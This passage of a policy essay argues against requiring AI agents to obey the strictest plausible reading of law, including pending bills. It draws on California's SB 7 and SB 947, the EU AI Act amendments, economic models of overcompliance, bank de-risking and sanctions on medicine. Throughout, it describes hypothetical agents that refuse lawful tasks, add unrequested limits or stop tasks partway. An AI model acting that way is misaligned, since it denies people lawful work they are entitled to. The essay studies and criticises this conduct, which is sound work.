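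Both houses passed SB 7 in September 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October. In his veto message, reprinted in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), he objected that the notice requirement would apply to "even the most innocuous tools" and that the limit on customer ratings would take away a useful way to reward good workers. He also wanted to see how well some forthcoming privacy regulations worked before adding a statute.

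Elletson (2025) reported in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* that McNerney promised a new proposal for 2026. He introduced SB 947 in February 2026, and the law firm Crowell & Moring describes it as an updated version that addresses the governor's concerns. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. According to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must have a human corroborate the decision, and can't use the system's output if the human can't corroborate the decision. The advance notices, the limit on customer ratings and the coverage of contractors are gone. The law starts on 1 July 2027.

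An agent that began obeying SB 7 when it passed would have stopped firing Californians on its own more than 21 months before any employer had to. A defender of the strictest-plausible rule could fairly call that a success. But the agent would also have refused to score staff mainly on customer ratings, and refused to use scheduling software until everyone had received 30 days' notice, neither of which California has ever required. The governor vetoed the bill partly because of those provisions.

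The veto also gave McNerney a reason to write a narrower bill. If employers' agents had already been treating SB 7 as law, the veto and the negotiation that followed would have changed much less.

### How much weight each kind of law deserves

An agent's response to the ban on dismissal by software alone should depend on the ban's legal status at the time. The ban was in a pending bill until October 2025. For the next sixteen weeks it was only a senator's promise, and then it was in a pending bill again. It was adopted in September 2026 but has not yet taken effect.

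| Status | Example | What an agent could reasonably do |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted, not yet in force | SB 947 before July 2027 | Do the lawful work, warn the principal about the start date, and avoid commitments that will become unlawful |
| Pending | SB 7 before the veto | Mention the bill when it bears on a decision, and prefer a reversible option if it costs about the same |
| Officially announced | McNerney's promise of a new bill | Mention it in long-term planning |
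| Merely predicted | A forecast that California will ban software rankings | Treat it as a business risk, like a forecast of interest rates |
| Soft law (standards and guidelines without legal force) | A voluntary framework for managing AI risks | Use it as evidence of what reasonable care already requires |

Adopted law deserves the most weight because the legislature has already decided what the law requires and when it starts. The start date gives people time to prepare. If an employer asks its agent in May 2027 to sign a three-year contract for dismissal software that leaves no room for human review, the agent should point out that using the software will be unlawful after June. The agent has no comparable reason to block a dismissal that is lawful in May.

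Even adopted law can be unclear. SB 947 doesn't define "primarily relies", as the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out, and the courts will probably have to define it. An agent applying the strictest plausible reading might demand corroboration whenever a software score played any noticeable part in a dismissal.

How much weight an announcement deserves depends on who makes it and whether an existing law gives it effect. In the United Kingdom, some tax changes take effect soon after the Budget speech because a 1968 statute lets the House of Commons give them temporary legal force by resolution. An ordinary promise to legislate deserves much less weight. In July 2024, the British government said it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful AI models, but it had not introduced such a bill by the end of 2025.

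Most soft law isn't on its way to becoming law, so it doesn't really belong on the same scale as bills and predicted laws. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, publishes an AI Risk Management Framework that companies may follow or ignore. But jurors judge negligence partly by how common a precaution is, so a voluntary standard may help determine what current law requires if most companies follow it, though probably not if nobody does.

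### Adopted law can move away too

It is tempting to assume that an adopted law will bind on its start date. For AI law, that has been too confident.

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its main duties for "high-risk" systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. These systems include ones that employers use to decide on promotions and dismissals. An employer using one would have had to assign competent people to oversee it and tell affected workers about its use. On 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, an amending regulation entered into force. It moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

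The amendment added bans as well as a delay. According to Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, it prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. Few forecasters in 2024 could have predicted both the delay and the new bans.

Colorado adopted a broad AI Act in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect, with a law based mainly on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the new version removed important safety and testing requirements. An agent that began obeying the 2024 Act when it was adopted would have spent two years following rules that never took effect.

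An agent following the strictest-plausible rule might count any law that will probably bind by 2028. It would have obeyed the EU's high-risk duties early when they were due to bind in August 2026, and it would still obey them early after the amendment moved that date to December 2027. The EU's legislature gave employers another sixteen months, but the agent would deny them that time. This is hard to reconcile with protecting people's collective control over their institutions, which includes deciding when a law starts.

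### How often do bills become law?

Few bills introduced in the US Congress become law. In *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (2017), John Nay counted nearly 70,000 bills introduced between 2001 and 2015, of which 2,513, or about 3.6%, became law. That percentage somewhat understates how much proposed text becomes law, because Congress often copies one bill into a larger one.

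State AI bills become law more often than federal bills. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131, or about 11.6%, were enacted. The association lobbies for a single national standard, so it has a reason to count state bills generously. Still, an agent using a 5% threshold and only these base rates would ignore the average federal bill and obey the average state AI bill. If its list of jurisdictions covered every state, it would have had to obey more than a thousand AI bills in 2025.

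A sensible forecaster would also consider how far a bill has advanced. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *California Legislative Update* (2025), about a third of the almost 2,400 bills introduced in California that year reached the governor, so a bill on the governor's desk has much better odds than a new one. Nay found that facts such as whether the sponsor belongs to the majority party predict a new bill's fate better than its text does, but that the text is the better predictor after amendments.

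A bill's progress can also mislead late in the legislative process. SB 7 failed after passing both houses. In Utah, a bill that would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans cleared a House committee without dissent in 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader there to oppose it. According to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), the bill's sponsor told a panel in December that he plans to bring it back.

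An agent that refuses tasks because of bills that are unlikely to pass will make many mistaken refusals. Suppose it refuses 100 tasks, each because of a different bill with a 5% chance of passing. On average, 95 of those refusals concern conduct that the bills never make unlawful, and the other five concern conduct that was still lawful when the agent refused.

A ban can be likely even when each bill that would impose it is unlikely to pass. If twenty independent bills would each forbid the same act, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An agent that treats every bill with at least a 5% chance as binding has to comply with all twenty, although on average only one will pass.

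The 64% assumes the bills are independent, which they seldom are. If they are rival versions of one proposal and the legislature is certain to pass exactly one, the chance is 100%. If either all of them pass or none do, it is 5%. An election can change the chances of many bills at once. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. It also reports that Congress's response is unclear and that some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special panel on AI. An agent that obeyed predicted law might have behaved differently the morning after the election, although no legislature had met.

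### How well can anyone forecast a court?

When current law is unclear, the agent needs to predict how judges will rule instead of what legislators will pass. The evidence on predicting rulings is better, though most of it comes from unusually hard cases.

In *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (2004), Theodore Ruger and colleagues compared how well a simple statistical model and a group of legal experts predicted the outcomes of the US Supreme Court's 2002 cases before they were decided. The model got 75% right and the experts 59%. In *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (2017), Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman reported a model that got about 70% right across nearly two centuries of decisions. But the modern Court reverses roughly two-thirds of the decisions it reviews, so always guessing "reverse" would be nearly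 as accurate as these models.

Models also tend to be less accurate when they have to predict future decisions. In *Using Machine Learning to Predict Decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (2020), Masha Medvedeva, Michel Vols and Martijn Wieling report an average accuracy of 75%, but only 58% to 68% when their system learned from older cases and predicted newer ones. *Legal Judgment Prediction: If You Are Going to Do It, Do It Right* (2023), by Medvedeva and Pauline McBride, surveys more than 150 papers on the subject and finds that only about 7% actually forecast decisions. Many of the others used text that judges had written after they knew the outcome.

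Language models can read the arguments in a case. In 2024, the Supreme Court lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Claude 3 Opus the briefs in 37 cases and asked it to decide them. It agreed with the Court in 27, or 73%. A current model asked to forecast the Court's decisions may well do better, since models have improved a great deal and Unikowsky asked for the right answer rather than a forecast.

All of these forecasters would do much better than 70% in everyday matters, where the law is mostly settled, but an agent hardly needs a forecast there. It needs one for contested questions, where applying the strictest-plausible rule is harder than picking the likelier side. To disregard a strict reading at a 5% threshold, the agent must be confident that the reading has less than a 5% chance of being right. A forecaster that gets a quarter of contested cases wrong can rarely be that confident. In practice,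 almost any reading that a competent lawyer could argue will count as plausible under a low threshold.

US federal courts make such forecasts when they have to apply state law that the state's courts haven't settled. They make an "Erie guess" about how the state's highest court would rule. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest this as a model for agents, with limits on what may go into the prediction. A judge can't base the guess on a swing justice being easy to bribe. Similarly, an agent shouldn't treat an act as lawful because it could hide the evidence or persuade the president to grant a pardon.

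The comparison also shows that forecasting should be limited to what existing law means. A federal judge making an Erie guess doesn't consider what the state legislature might pass next year.

### Law that nobody has adopted

If a court decides next year that an existing statute has always required human review, its ruling will usually apply to a dismissal from last month, but a new statute requiring review usually won't. The US Constitution and Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights both forbid retroactive criminal laws. Legislatures sometimes make tax and other civil laws retroactive, but this is unusual, and they normally say so explicitly. An agent that refuses a task because of an ambiguous statute may therefore save its principal from a penalty, but refusing because of a bill normally won't, since the new law wouldn't apply to the task.

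The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave a more general reason to wait. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he imagined a king named Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways, such as keeping his rules secret or changing them so often that nobody can plan around them. Fuller argued that a system that fails badly enough in any of these ways isn't law. Predicted law is like Rex's secret rules in that it has no published text, and a bill's text can change often, as SB 7's did when it went through eight versions in one year.

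A defender could answer that Fuller was writing about rulers who punish people. An agent that holds back punishes nobody, and a company may choose to be cautious, much as a shop may decline to sell a legal product. This answer holds as long as customers can go elsewhere. If a government imposed the strictest-plausible rule, or if nearly every developer adopted it, people would live under restrictions that no legislature had passed and that they couldn't challenge in court.

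Kolt and colleagues argue for aligning AI systems with law mainly because democracies make it through transparent, publicly accountable processes. A bill has been through only part of such a process, and a predicted law has been through none of it.

### Steering agents by filing a bill

In most legislatures, a single member can introduce a bill. If agents obey bills, that member gains power over everyone who uses them.

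Suppose the chair of a state's insurance committee is friendly with the local brokers and files a bill that would let only licensed humans compare insurance policies. Forecasters give it an 8% chance of passing, and AI agents in that state treat any bill with at least a 5% chance as binding, so they stop comparing policies. The chair doesn't need to hold a hearing, and has a good reason never to hold a vote, because the bill might lose. A good forecaster would lower the odds as the bill sat idle, but the chair could file another one. A lobbyist who persuaded the chair to file the bill would get most of what a statute could achieve, at a fraction of the cost.

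The threshold protects against hopeless bills from members with no influence, but not against influential members, who are the most likely to abuse the power.

O'Keefe and colleagues worry about a similar problem in ordinary law-following AI. If a single district judge could change how every agent interprets the law, people would put enormous pressure on judges, and one judge's odd philosophy would spread to every agent at once. They suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. The insurance chair has none of the constraints that apply even to a lone judge, who has to hear both sides and give reasons, and whose ruling a higher court can reverse.

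Obeying bills would also make it harder to forecast whether they will pass, because a forecaster would have to predict the effects of agents obeying the forecast. If agents stopped comparing policies, the companies that sell such comparisons would have less business to defend and might stop opposing the bill, which would raise its chances. Or the bill's supporters might lose interest because they already had what they wanted.

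### Tightening counts and loosening mostly doesn't

Under the formula, a bill that forbids something can bind an agent before it becomes law, but a bill that would legalise something can't lift an existing restriction. American AI law in 2026 has plenty of examples of both.

The federal plan to override state AI laws changed twice within six months in 2026. In June, Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reported on a bipartisan House proposal to let federal law override state AI laws for three years. In July, its two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. By November, one of the sponsors had outlined a version that would leave stricter state laws in place.

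When a state law is already in force, any law-following agent would be right to ignore pending bills and predictions about future law. Laws that aren't yet in force are harder to handle. Suppose a state's audit requirement starts next year unless Congress overrides it first, and forecasters think there is a 90% chance that Congress will. The requirement still has a 10% chance of becoming binding, so an agent that follows any requirement with more than a 5% chance of binding would obey it now.

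If legislatures loosen requirements about as often as they tighten them, agents will on average be stricter than the eventual law. The Colorado and EU changes suggest that loosening isn't rare for AI laws.

### People who act before the vote

A serious reply to all of these objections is that if everyone may carry on until a law takes effect, the people who move fastest gain the most. A company that expects a ban on some kind of data collection can collect as much as possible beforehand. By the time the ban arrives, the company may have too many customers for the legislature to stop it, which may be how ride-hailing companies won in California.

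Courts and treaty-makers have faced this problem before, and in a few areas law that isn't yet in force already restrains people.

Under the pending ordinance doctrine, courts in some American states let a town refuse a building permit that conflicts with a zoning change it is still considering. If a town is debating whether to allow only houses on a certain street, it can turn down a developer who rushes to get a permit for a petrol station before the vote. In *Boron Oil Co. v. Kimple* (1971), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania treated an ordinance as pending once the council had resolved to consider a particular rezoning scheme and had advertised public hearings on it. One council member's draft wouldn't be enough. Other states reject the doctrine. In Washington State, for example, officials generally judge a complete building permit application under the rules in force on the day the developer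 filed it.

International law has a similar rule for treaties. Governments often sign a treaty years before they ratify it, and only ratification fully binds them. In the meantime, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) requires a state that has signed to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state doesn't have to comply with the whole treaty, and it can end this duty by making clear that it won't join, as the United States did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

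The EU's version concerns directives, which require member states to achieve a result by a deadline through their own legislation. In *Inter-Environnement Wallonie* (1997), an environmental association challenged waste rules that the Belgian region of Wallonia had adopted before the deadline for a waste directive. The Court of Justice held that member states need not implement a directive before its deadline, but that until then they must not adopt measures liable to seriously compromise the result it requires.

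These precedents give the strictest-plausible rule only a little support. In each, a public body has committed itself to a particular text by advertising, signing or adopting it, and none requires anyone to obey a forecast. The treaty and directive rules apply to states rather than private people, and they demand much less than early compliance because they forbid only acts that would defeat the law's purpose. The zoning doctrine does affect private people, but it works through an official who refuses a permit, and they can challenge the refusal in court.

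An agent could adopt the narrower duty. Suppose an employer asks its agent on 29 June 2027 to rank 500 Californians and dismiss the lowest 100 overnight, explaining that it wants to finish before SB 947 requires a human to check. Those workers would permanently lose the protection, and the law's purpose is clear, so the agent has a fair case for asking a manager to look at each dismissal first. The case isn't overwhelming, because California's legislature could have chosen an earlier date. It would be weaker still for a routine dismissal in March, and an agent relying only on SB 7 in September 2025 would have had hardly any case.

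Legislatures can also stop people from rushing to act before new rules take effect. California lets a city council temporarily ban a land use while it studies new zoning rules. The ban needs a four-fifths vote and initially lasts 45 days, and the council can extend it to a total of two years. An agent that obeyed such a ban would be obeying the law in force.

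## What is lost when agents do less than the law allows?

An agent that follows the strictest plausible legal requirement mostly gives up useful, lawful work, and it never weighs that loss. A city council that freezes a land use for 45 days also gives up whatever people would have built, but its members can weigh the loss before they vote. The agent's losses are easy to miss because nobody records the app a developer never wrote or the medicine a supplier never shipped.

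People already do less than the law allows (overcompliance), and economists have a good model of why. In that model, the rule causes a different and often much larger loss. The measured cases are less clear, giving good reason to worry about cautious intermediaries but no reliable estimate of the damage.

### Why people overcomply

In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, Calfee and Craswell (1985) asked how a profit-seeking firm behaves when it doesn't know exactly where the legal limit lies. One of their examples is a railway whose engines throw sparks into neighbouring fields.

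Let *x* be the amount of fire risk the railway creates, for example by running more trains or spending less on spark arresters. The risk brings the railway a benefit *B(x)* and causes the neighbours a loss *L(x)*. The best level for everyone together is *x∗*, where a little more risk would benefit the railway as much as it harms the neighbours. In symbols, *B′(x∗)* = *L′(x∗)*, where the prime means the rate of change as *x* rises.

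The railway has to choose *x* before it learns where a court will put the limit. *F(x)* is the chance that *x* turns out to be illegal. If it does, the railway pays for all the harm, so its expected payoff is:

*P(x)* = *B(x)* − *F(x)L(x)*

Raising *x* slightly changes this payoff at the rate *B′(x)* − *F(x)L′(x)* − *F′(x)L(x)*. At *x∗*, *L′* can replace *B′*, which gives:

(1 − *F(x∗)*)*L′(x∗)* − *F′(x∗)L(x∗)*

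The first term gives the railway an incentive to take more risk. A little more *x* causes extra harm of *L′(x∗)*, and the railway has a 1 − *F(x∗)* chance of not having to pay for it.

The second term has the opposite effect. A little more *x* raises the chance that a court finds the railway over the limit, at the rate *F′(x∗)*. A railway found over the limit pays for all of *L(x∗)*, including harm it would have caused by running its trains legally. If the second term is larger, the expression is negative, and the railway does better by overcomplying, which means cutting its risk below *x∗*.

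Firms can overcomply even if courts are as likely to be too lenient as too strict, and firms that dislike risk will overcomply more. Undercompliance is more likely when the best level of risk is close to zero, because firms then have little harm to pay for.

The result changes when violators pay only for the harm their violation adds. Suppose a railway causes $1,000 of damage on average but would cause $900 at the legal limit. It now owes $100 instead of $1,000. A railway just over the limit owes almost nothing, so it gains nothing by staying well under the limit. The second term disappears, and the first can't be negative, so uncertainty never causes overcompliance and normally causes undercompliance.

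### What the rule does differently

This example uses invented numbers to compare the strictest-plausible rule with the best outcome. Let *B(x)* = 12*x* − *x*² and *L(x)* = *x*², and suppose the legal limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 4. The net benefit to everyone, *B* − *L*, is highest at *x* = 3, where it is 27 − 9 = 18.

At that level, there is a 50% chance that the conduct is illegal, and the chance rises by 0.5 for each unit of *x*. The marginal incentive is (0.5 × 6) − (0.5 × 9) = −1.5, so a self-interested party holds back. Its expected payoff works out at 12*x* − *x*³/2, which is highest when *x* is about 2.83. The net benefit there is about 17.9, so overcompliance costs less than 0.1. (If violators paid only for added harm, the party would go too far instead, to about 3.46.)

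An agent following the strictest-plausible rule reduces *F(x)* to zero regardless of *B(x)*, as if any chance of a breach carried an infinite penalty. If every limit between 2 and 4 counts as plausible, the agent stops at 2. The net benefit falls to 16, a loss more than thirty times as large as the self-interested party's.

The loss grows quickly when the law becomes less clear or when someone finds a strange reading of it.

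| Where the limit might be | Self-interested party | Agent following the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Between 2 and 4 | Chooses 2.83, net benefit 17.9 | Chooses 2, net benefit 16 |
| Between 1 and 5 | Chooses 3.12, net benefit 18.0 | Chooses 1, net benefit 10 |
| Between 2 and 4, with a 5% chance that it is 0.5 instead | Chooses 2.83, net benefit 17.9 | Chooses 0.5, net benefit 5.5 |

In the last row, a far-fetched reading of the law just meets a 5% plausibility threshold. The self-interested party barely changes its behavior because it gives the reading only a 5% weight, much as tax advisers grade their confidence in a legal position, but the agent gives up more than two-thirds of the net benefit.

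In the second row, the extra uncertainty makes the party bolder, because each small increase in *x* now raises its chance of exceeding the limit by only half as much. The rule, by contrast, can only make the agent more timid. The law professors Scott Baker and Alex Raskolnikov explain in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that firms can even gain from vague law when they need advance approval from a cautious regulator. Such a regulator approves only conduct that seems well inside the limit, and more uncertainty makes borderline conduct more likely to seem that way. An agent following the rule also approves conduct in advance, but only the strict readings affect its answer, so nobody gains when the lenient readings become more lenient.

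The agent also doesn't respond when the work becomes more valuable. If *B(x)* rises to 16*x* − *x*², the best level rises to 4 and the self-interested party moves up to about 3.27. Because the agent stays at 2, the loss from its caution rises from 2 to 8.

Lawmakers also can't correct the agent's caution by adjusting penalties, one of the remedies Calfee and Craswell propose. In the original example, a court that made violators pay 80% of the harm would lead the self-interested party to choose exactly 3. The agent wouldn't respond, because it doesn't consider the size of the penalty.

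The comparison so far favors self-interest because it assumes that courts catch every violation. If they catch only one in five, the party chooses 5, well past any plausible limit, and the net benefit drops to 10. The strict agent does much better, with 16, but an ordinary law-following agent that aimed for the middle of the range would choose 3 and achieve the full 18. Weak enforcement is therefore a good reason to want agents that obey the law, but it does little to justify holding them to the strictest version of it.

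A better defence is that people may underestimate the harm. If the true harm is 2*x*², the best level is 2, where the strict agent stops. The net benefit there is 12, compared with 9 for the agent that chose 3. Gradual disempowerment could well be a harm of this kind, since no single user bears it. But the agent would have stopped at 2 even if people had overestimated the harm, because its choice depends on how widely lawyers disagree, and there is no particular reason for that to correspond to how much damage the conduct does.

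### People who find caution expensive

The model has a single railway, but in practice people differ in how burdensome caution is for them. *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* (Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, 2024) argues that vague law can help address these differences.

Negligence law generally requires everyone to take the care that would suit an average person, because courts can't easily measure each individual's abilities. If people know exactly how much care that is, most take that much. Someone who could easily do more has no reason to, and someone who finds that much care burdensome takes it anyway to avoid liability. In Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci's numerical example, more than 95% of people take the same amount of care.

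When a legal standard is vague, people take different levels of care for two reasons. First, when nobody is sure what the law requires, a little more care always gives a little more protection from liability, so people who find care easier take more of it. Second, people guess what is "reasonable" partly from their own circumstances. A driver with quick reactions may suppose that most drivers have them, and so expect the legal standard to be high.

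More vagueness isn't always better. In Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci's example, when everyone shares the same uncertain beliefs about the legal standard, the combined cost of accidents and precautions first rises with uncertainty, then falls almost to the ideal, then rises again once the law is too vague to deter anyone. The exact pattern depends on the formulas they chose. People who guess the standard from their own circumstances can also get it wrong, because those who do something dangerous every day may think it normal.

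Still, the mechanism shows who would bear the cost of a uniform strict rule. In the example, *x* is the level of care, expected accident losses are 1/*x*, and each person pays *c* per unit of care. Suppose the strictest plausible standard is *x* = 3 and everyone's agent insists on it.

| Cost of a unit of care (*c*) | Best level of care | Total cost at the best level | Total cost at the strictest level |
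|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 12.33 |

Someone who can take care cheaply is barely affected, while someone for whom care is expensive pays about three times as much as necessary. A bank with a large legal department might be in the first row of the table and a village sports club in the last.

Any law-following AI might remove some of the useful variation. If most agents run on a few underlying models, they will tend to give everyone the same estimate of what the law requires. But unlike an agent following the strictest-plausible rule, one that weighs the burden of a precaution would still treat the bank and the sports club differently.

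### Apps that disappeared after the GDPR

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) provides figures on lawful products lost to regulation. The study tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store quarterly from mid-2016 to late 2019. The GDPR took effect in May 2018, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever was larger.

About 100,000 apps had been leaving the app store each quarter, and that number jumped to 600,000 around the time the GDPR took effect. Roughly a third of the available apps disappeared, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

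The apps that left together accounted for about 3% of total usage. The loss of new apps may matter more. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall, which suggests that developers can't predict which of their ideas will succeed. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose about 32% of the value they got from apps. That figure leaves out privacy benefits that consumers don't notice.

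The figure for exits is probably too high. Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns of the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out that Google was removing old apps at the same time, having announced in December 2017 that apps would soon have to support newer versions of Android. The first big drop, of 116,654 apps in a single day, came in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, had no similar fall.

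Janßen and colleagues also had no unaffected group of apps for comparison. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers left the store, but so did 37.7% to 50% of apps from each of six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. They take this as a sign of the GDPR's worldwide reach, but Google's clear-out could explain it at least as well.

The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to a change at Google, because it happened in Apple's store too. But a simple before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

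None of these totals isolates overcompliance, because they mix apps that were breaking the law, apps whose owners couldn't afford to comply and apps whose owners gave up out of caution. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers, whose answers give some idea of the reasons. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. One respondent had removed several small apps to minimise risk because the legal position was so unclear.

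AI agents could reduce part of this problem. An agent can draft a privacy notice in minutes, so a small developer would need to spend less on lawyers. But the part caused by caution would grow under the strictest-plausible rule. A developer in 2018 had one published regulation to obey and could decide that a slight risk was worth taking. An agent following the strict rule would refuse to build any app whose use of data was legally doubtful, even if the doubt came only from a bill or a forecast of future law. If success is as unpredictable as it appears from the figures, some of those apps would have been very popular.

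### Banks that drop whole groups of customers

Banks must watch for money laundering, terrorist financing and sanctions breaches, and mistakes can be expensive. In 2014, the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay nearly $9 billion for breaking American sanctions. Checking customers one by one takes staff time, so some banks avoid entire groups, such as money-transfer businesses or charities that work in war zones. SNIS, a Swiss research network, treats this "de-risking" as a form of overcompliance.

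Closing a charity's account can make sense for a bank even when the charity is almost certainly honest. Suppose the account earns the bank $1,000 a year, and the bank sees a 1 in 10,000 chance that it will lead to a $100 million penalty. The expected penalty is $10,000, so the bank closes the account. In deciding this, the bank doesn't count the loss to the people the charity feeds.

According to SNIS, de-risking has reduced the work of humanitarian organisations. It is hard to say how many honest customers lose their accounts this way, and banks also drop customers who don't make them money.

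A company that develops AI agents is in a similar position to the bank. It earns very little from any one task but could lose a great deal from a single scandal, so it may prefer a stricter rule than its users would choose.

Agents can check facts cheaply. A bank that would otherwise close a charity's account might keep it if an agent could examine every payment for a few cents. Requiring agents to follow the strictest plausible reading of the law would waste much of this advantage. An agent would still refuse a payment if one plausible reading of sanctions law prohibited it, however thoroughly the agent had established that the charity was honest.

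### Medicine for Iran

American sanctions on Iran are a good test of whether an explicit exemption is enough to reassure people. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours strong sanctions, says that a 2012 statute imposing broad financial sanctions also barred the president from sanctioning food, medicine or medical devices (FDD, 2019). The Treasury issued detailed guidance on the exceptions in 2013.

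The United States reimposed its nuclear-related sanctions on Iran in 2018. That November, Daily Times' *Fresh sanctions on Iran are already choking off medicine imports, economists say* reported that some European banks were refusing to process payments, although the law allowed humanitarian trade. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* describes a European company that refused to sell special bandages for patients with epidermolysis bullosa, an inherited disease that makes the skin blister and tear very easily, even though the bandages were exempt from the sanctions.

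The amount of trade lost is much harder to estimate. NIAC, an Iranian-American group that opposes broad sanctions, says exempted trade between the United States and Iran averaged $7.6 million a month after September 2018, and $3.5 million between August 2019 and July 2021. But FDD cites European statistics showing that EU medicine exports to Iran kept growing in 2019. Both can be true, since a country's total medicine imports may rise while one kind of bandage becomes impossible to buy.

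Overcompliance also can't explain every lost sale. Human Rights Watch (2019) puts much of the blame on the sanctions against Iranian banks, which undercut the exemptions because importers needed a way to pay. A European bank that refused to deal with a sanctioned Iranian bank may have been obeying the law. SNIS planned to survey about 400 people at companies that export food, medicine and vaccines, and described the project as the first empirical study of its questions, so there was little systematic evidence on them.

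Even so, this is probably the closest parallel to the strictest-plausible rule, because the refusals continued after the government had said in writing that the goods were legal. Under the rule, an exemption helps only if the transaction qualifies on every plausible reading. An agent might be certain that the bandages are exempt and still decline the order, because on one strict reading the exemption doesn't cover the insurance on the shipment. A human exporter can call the Treasury, get a reassuring answer and go ahead, but the agent could do so only if the answer made the strict reading too unlikely to count as plausible.

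### When refusing is the dangerous choice

In all these cases, people lose something they wanted, and sometimes a refusal puts them in danger. The 2025 workshop on law-following AI considered an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to engage a lawful target. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that this could be catastrophic for human allies relying on the weapon. They give equal weight to the opposite mistake, in which a weapon with permissive targeting standards would cause unnecessary harm to civilians.

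Suppose an autonomous weapon is guarding a convoy when a truck drives towards it at speed. The driver is in civilian clothes, but the weapon's sensors suggest that he is carrying explosives. The laws of war protect civilians unless they are taking a direct part in hostilities, which states often treat as undefined and largely undefinable. There will therefore often be a strict reading that protects the driver, and a weapon following the strictest plausible rule would hold its fire. The soldiers might have been safer with an ordinary gun, because they would have known that they had to fire it themselves.

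The law of war already contains some caution. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Complying with the strictest plausible requirement would add a second margin of safety, and an enemy who knew about it could disguise every attack to fall within the doubtful area.

Many people would accept that cost because a weapon that fires wrongly kills someone, which can't be undone. But wrongly holding fire may also lead to someone's death. The earlier argument for waiting assumed that only acting was irreversible, which is often false in combat.

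Civilian agents could cause less dramatic harm by stopping partway through a task. An agent moving a hospital's prescription records to a new system might discover halfway through that a strict reading of privacy law forbids storing them there. If it stops immediately, doctors will have half their patients' records in each system. Refusing at the start would have been safer, and finishing the job might be too. The formula doesn't help the agent avoid this harm, because it assesses each act separately and treats stopping as one more act that may or may not be in the permitted set.

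Good design can reduce these dangers. An agent can check the law before it begins, raise doubts early and leave its work in a state where a person can take over. O'Keefe and colleagues note that developers already have to avoid over-refusal, which makes a system less useful without making anyone safer. But a handover works only if a person is available and there is enough time, and the soldiers in the convoy may have only a few seconds.

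## Which lawful activities would be discouraged, and who would bear it?

The strictest-plausible rule would mostly discourage activities whose legality people argue about, such as criticising a company, reporting from leaked documents, organising a strike or treating a patient under a vague statute. The burden would fall on people who can't easily get the work done another way, and on the readers, patients and colleagues who rely on them.

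Discouraging lawful strikes, protests and reporting is a bigger problem for the strictest-plausible rule than for most cautious rules. People use these activities to control their institutions, and the best reason to adopt the rule is to protect that control.

### Two kinds of mistake

Lawyers say a law has a chilling effect when it makes people give up lawful activity, and they mostly use the term for speech. Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978) defines the effect as a regulation deterring people from protected speech that it wasn't aimed at. For example, libel law targets false statements, but an editor may drop a true story because she doubts she could prove it in court. Schauer has no objection when libel law deters lies, since that is its purpose.

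Schauer starts from the fact that courts make mistakes. Witnesses misremember and judges misread statutes, so any legal system will sometimes punish protected speech and sometimes permit unlawful speech. A rule that reduces one mistake usually increases the other, so lawmakers have to decide which is worse. In criminal trials, they require proof beyond reasonable doubt because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Schauer thinks the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects free speech, reflects a similar judgement that wrongly suppressing speech is worse than wrongly permitting it. He concludes that legal rules should lean towards permitting speech.

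A little algebra shows how far the strictest-plausible rule leans the other way. Let *p* be the chance that some speech is unlawful, *W* the cost of wrongly permitting it and *S* the cost of wrongly suppressing it. Suppression has the lower expected cost only if:

*pW* > (1 − *p*)*S*

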